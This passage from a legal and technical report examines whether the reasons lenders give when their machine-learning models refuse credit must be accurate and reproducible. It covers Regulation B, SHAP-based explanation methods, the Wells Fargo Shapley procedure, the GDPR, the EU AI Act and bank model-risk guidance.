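The first method selects income and credit history, and the second selects savings and income. The CFPB accepts both methods, so the same refusal can have more than one lawful list of reasons.

Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either example, but the interpretation does not define that term. Both examples also assume a scoring system that gives each factor its own points. A neural network does not assign points this way, so a lender that uses one has to devise a comparable calculation and defend it.

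The record-keeping rule covers what the applicant received better than how the lender produced it. The CFPB requires creditors to keep the application, other recorded information used to evaluate it, the notice and any written statement of specific reasons. Creditors must keep applications for 25 months, which the CFPB says usually run from the date of the notice. Neither provision mentions seeds, background records or software versions. Some of this material might count as information used to evaluate the application, but an explanation computed after the refusal was not used in that evaluation. An auditor a year later should find the stated reasons but may not be able to regenerate them.

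A creditor may also leave the reasons out of the refusal notice and instead tell applicants that they have a right to them. It might then run its explanation software only when someone asks, perhaps after retraining the model. The duty of accuracy implies that the creditor should explain the model that refused the applicant, so it would need to keep the old version.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

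The CFPB once gave more specific guidance on AI. The ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported on a circular that barred creditors from using complex algorithms if this left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. A later CFPB circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), covered how creditors that use AI should use the sample forms in Regulation B.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on the same day, including both circulars, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The Federal Register notice (2025) gives general grounds, such as reducing compliance burdens and cutting back enforcement. According to the notice, the withdrawal is not necessarily final, but the CFPB will not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

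The duty still applies after the withdrawal, which removed only an explanation of it. Shanklin and colleagues point out that the statute and the official interpretation of Regulation B stayed in place. A lender may now face less scrutiny from the CFPB, although other federal regulators and the states have powers over many lenders.

The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), followed in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. It removes the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group, and changes the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes. It does not amend the sections on notices and record-keeping, and the CFPB states that it creates no new or revised disclosure duties. The NCLC, a consumer law organisation, strongly criticises the rule in *CFPB Guts Core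 Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, but its main objections concern discrimination, discouragement and special programmes.

The rule may nevertheless make accurate reasons more important. Under the CFPB's new interpretation, a neutral factor is unlawful only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to treat a protected group differently. An applicant who suspects this needs evidence of what the lender relied on, and the notice may be the only evidence they ever see.

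### The Wells Fargo procedure

Nobody has to use random sampling to write a notice. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a method without it. All of them worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. It has four steps:

1. Choose a reference applicant whom the model would approve.
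2. Convert both applicants' predicted probabilities of default to log-odds, and take the difference.
3. Divide the difference among the factors by calculating their Shapley values, with the reference applicant's values standing in for any factor treated as absent.
4. Select the factors with the largest values.

To get exact values, the lender has to run a model with $K$ factors on $2^K$ combinations of the two applicants' values. With 20 factors, that is about a million combinations, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable. They recommend combining correlated factors in larger models. They reject LIME for this purpose because a refused applicant and an approved one may be too far apart for a linear function to describe the model between them.

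If the lender keeps the model and the reference applicant fixed, the procedure gives the same exact values on every run. It can still give different reasons if the lender groups the factors differently. Nair and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, using a neural network with ten inputs. One refused applicant had a predicted default probability of 85.8%, above the 25% limit. The table shows the largest contributions to that applicant's log-odds.

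| Factor | Each factor separately | Related factors grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts 30 days past due | 1.850 | Part of "late payments" |
| Amount past due | 1.712 | Part of "late payments" |
| Age of oldest credit account | 1.565 | 1.785 |
| Accounts 60 days past due | 0.984 | Part of "late payments" |
| Late payments as a group | | 4.476 |

If the notice had room for only two reasons, the separate calculation would name two measures of late payment and leave out the age of the applicant's credit, which the grouped calculation would include. The grouped version seems better here because the three measures of late payment overlap heavily. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) notes that a group's value does not show which fact to name in the notice. A large contribution from revolving credit, for example, could reflect high use of the available credit,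 a high balance or a low limit.

The same paper warns that even if contributions add up exactly, the reference may not be appropriate. Nair and colleagues used a reference with a default probability of 1.6%, well within the approved range. Shanklin and colleagues prefer one near the approval line, partly because the first of the CFPB's two example methods uses people who barely passed. They also argue that applicants should learn from a notice where they fell short of qualifying, not of excellence.

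However, a reference near the line is less consistent, because the nearest approvable point differs from one applicant to the next. Nair and colleagues say this could be hard to explain to customers, and note that the line itself is estimated from data, so retraining may move it. A single reference for everyone treats applicants more uniformly but may give them less useful explanations.

Shanklin and colleagues show that the procedure contains an implicit test of faithfulness. Picking the $k$ largest contributions always gives the notice $N$ that maximises

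$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right)$$

Here $D$ is a random group of factors, drawn with Kernel SHAP's weights, and $x^{\setminus D}$ is the application with those factors set to the reference applicant's values. The first quantity is the resulting drop in the score $s$, and the second is the share of the notice's reasons that $D$ contains. A notice does well if the score tends to drop more when $D$ contains more of the notice's reasons.

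For the hypothetical lender, the correct pair of reasons, low income and low savings, has a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.36 for low income and a short file. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ranked the two pairs differently, but the correct pair scores higher on this test.

But Regulation B does not adopt this test. Its official interpretation does not define a principal reason as one with a large Shapley value or explain how to rank factors that act together. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender must still justify dividing joint effects in this way, because the division can hide the factor whose correction would help the applicant most.

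### Whether two different lists can both comply

Two runs that name different reasons can sometimes both comply, but not when they are reruns of one method that disagree badly. In the hypothetical lender's model, a single random order gives either "low income, short file" or "low savings, short file". Low income and low savings contribute equally, and each contributes more than the short file. If the short file is a principal reason, low income and low savings must be too. Each list omits one of them, so neither list complies.

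Alice's lists fail for a similar reason. If the first list contains all her principal reasons, the second contains none of them, so at least one must be wrong. Each list also omits at least one of her top three reasons, judged by the median attributions over Hwang and colleagues' five runs.

Near-ties are different. Suppose four factors contribute 2.0, 1.5, 0.51 and 0.50, and the third and fourth swap places between runs. A notice with three reasons would name factors the model scored, whichever of the two it included. Regulation B sets no cut-off for a principal reason, so either list seems defensible. The lender could avoid the problem by naming all four.

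Different methods can also produce different lawful lists of reasons, as the CFPB's two examples show. A lender may choose its method, but the result of each run must still be accurate. The applicant receives one notice, and the duty of accuracy applies to that notice, not to the average of many. This is an inference from the wording of the CFPB's interpretation, which predates the problem and does not mention random sampling.

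Lin and Wang, who studied how stable SHAP rankings are in credit models, write that regulators require "clear and consistent reasons", but the official interpretation of Regulation B does not require consistency. Caraker and colleagues observe that a lender's notice can change solely because of the random seed used in training. Even if so, such a change does not by itself breach the regulation. If the retrained model relies on different factors, the notice has to change to stay accurate, and repeating the old reasons would be a violation.

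The same reasoning applies when a language model reviews applications. If a lender uses both a scoring system and a separate review, the official interpretation requires the reasons to come from the part that the applicant failed. If that part is a review based on judgement, the reasons must relate to what "the person making the decision" actually reviewed. That phrase fits software awkwardly, but the general requirement to describe the factors "actually considered" does not depend on who considered them. A lender whose language model invents reasons would therefore be in breach, even if the model gave the same reasons on every run.

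These rules give identical applicants no general right to identical reasons. The Act bans discrimination on grounds such as race, sex and age in any aspect of a credit transaction. Differences caused only by random numbers are not discrimination of that kind, but they would become suspect if a lender reran its software only for some groups of applicants.

### Automated decisions in the European Union

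When software makes a decision that significantly affects someone, without meaningful human involvement, Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough.

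The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither would be concise and easy to understand. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

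This judgment, like Regulation B, requires accuracy. If a simpler substitute model behaved differently for that person, an explanation of the substitute would not describe the procedure actually applied. The judgment does not address whether a second request must produce the same explanation.

The Court's suggestion also allows more variation than a list of principal reasons does. Suppose the hypothetical lender refuses anyone who scores above 3. One run produces the explanation that adequate savings would have led to approval, and another produces the same explanation about income. Either change would lower the score from 5.7 to 1.7, so both explanations are true and the lender could send either one. Someone with access to the model could check each of them.

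One could still argue that the GDPR indirectly protects some consistency. The Court linked the right to an explanation to the right to contest the decision, and a decision is harder to contest if its explanation keeps changing. But this argument rests on the law's purpose, and the Court laid down no such rule. A company that withholds information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. A court could use that information to rerun the system, but the judgment does not require the results to match.

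Article 86 of the AI Act gives a further right to people who believe a decision has significantly harmed them, if the decision relied on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. They can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right can apply when a human made the final decision. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

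It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. The AI Act's general application date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU amended the Act to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and until August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 is outside the chapter containing those duties, which suggests that it already applies. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it has no effect until the postponed rules apply.

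Article 86 implies that explanations must be accurate, since one that misstated the main elements of a decision would hardly be meaningful. It does not mention reruns or similar cases. Other parts of the Act require high-risk systems to keep logs and to perform consistently in accuracy and robustness, but these duties concern how the system operates and do not require its explanations to be reproducible.

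Caraker and colleagues argue that unstable feature rankings count as a "known and foreseeable circumstance" that Article 13 requires companies to disclose. But Article 13 governs the instructions a system's provider gives to the organisations using it, not the explanation a refused applicant receives. The item they cite also concerns circumstances that affect the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A separate item covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider might sensibly disclose the instability, but the Act does not clearly require this.

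### Public bodies and like cases

Administrative law comes closest to requiring like reasons for like cases. In *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada held that people can generally expect public bodies to treat like cases alike, and that the outcome should not depend merely on which official decides. Earlier decisions do not bind officials the way precedents bind courts, but an official who departs from a long-standing practice has to explain why.

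The judgment concerned human officials, so it extends to software only by analogy. If an outcome should not depend merely on which official handles the file, it is hard to see why it may depend on the software's random seed. An agency could explain treating two cases differently by pointing to a relevant difference between them, but a different seed is not a relevant difference. The analogy is strongest when the decision itself varies. If two people receive the same correct decision and the explanations emphasise different valid reasons, the judgment offers much less support for a complaint.

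Under US law, a government agency must also defend a decision with the reasons it gave when it acted, though it may elaborate on those reasons or make a fresh decision. In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied this rule to the government's decision to end a programme that protected some young immigrants from deportation. The Court refused to rely on new reasons that the department had issued in a memorandum nine months after the decision.

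An agency that reran its explanation software during a lawsuit and obtained better reasons would face the same objection. The rule gives it a strong incentive to store the original explanation and whatever it needs to show how the software produced it. Exact reproducibility would help prove that the original was genuine, but neither judgment requires it. Both judgments concern public bodies, so they impose no such duties on private lenders.

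### What bank supervisors expect

Only the guidance on banks' models deals directly with repeating a result. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its supervisory statement SS1/23 to banks permitted to calculate capital requirements with their own models. It expects these banks to document their models in enough detail for an independent expert to understand them and replicate their results. It also treats explainability as one factor a bank can consider when assessing how complex, and therefore how risky, a model is.

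In 2011, the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, saying that people unfamiliar with a model should be able to learn from its documentation how it works, what it assumes and where its limits lie. Such guidance sets out what supervisors expect but gives refused applicants no rights.

Neither document explicitly requires an explanation of an individual decision to be the same on every run. A supervisor could infer that requirement by treating the explanation software as a model. Both documents define a model broadly, as a quantitative method that turns input data into estimates or other outputs, and SHAP arguably fits. A bank would then have to document and test SHAP as it does its credit model. The bank could make a randomly sampled explanation replicable by recording the seed, the background records and the software version,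 but it would also have to examine the method's errors and limits.
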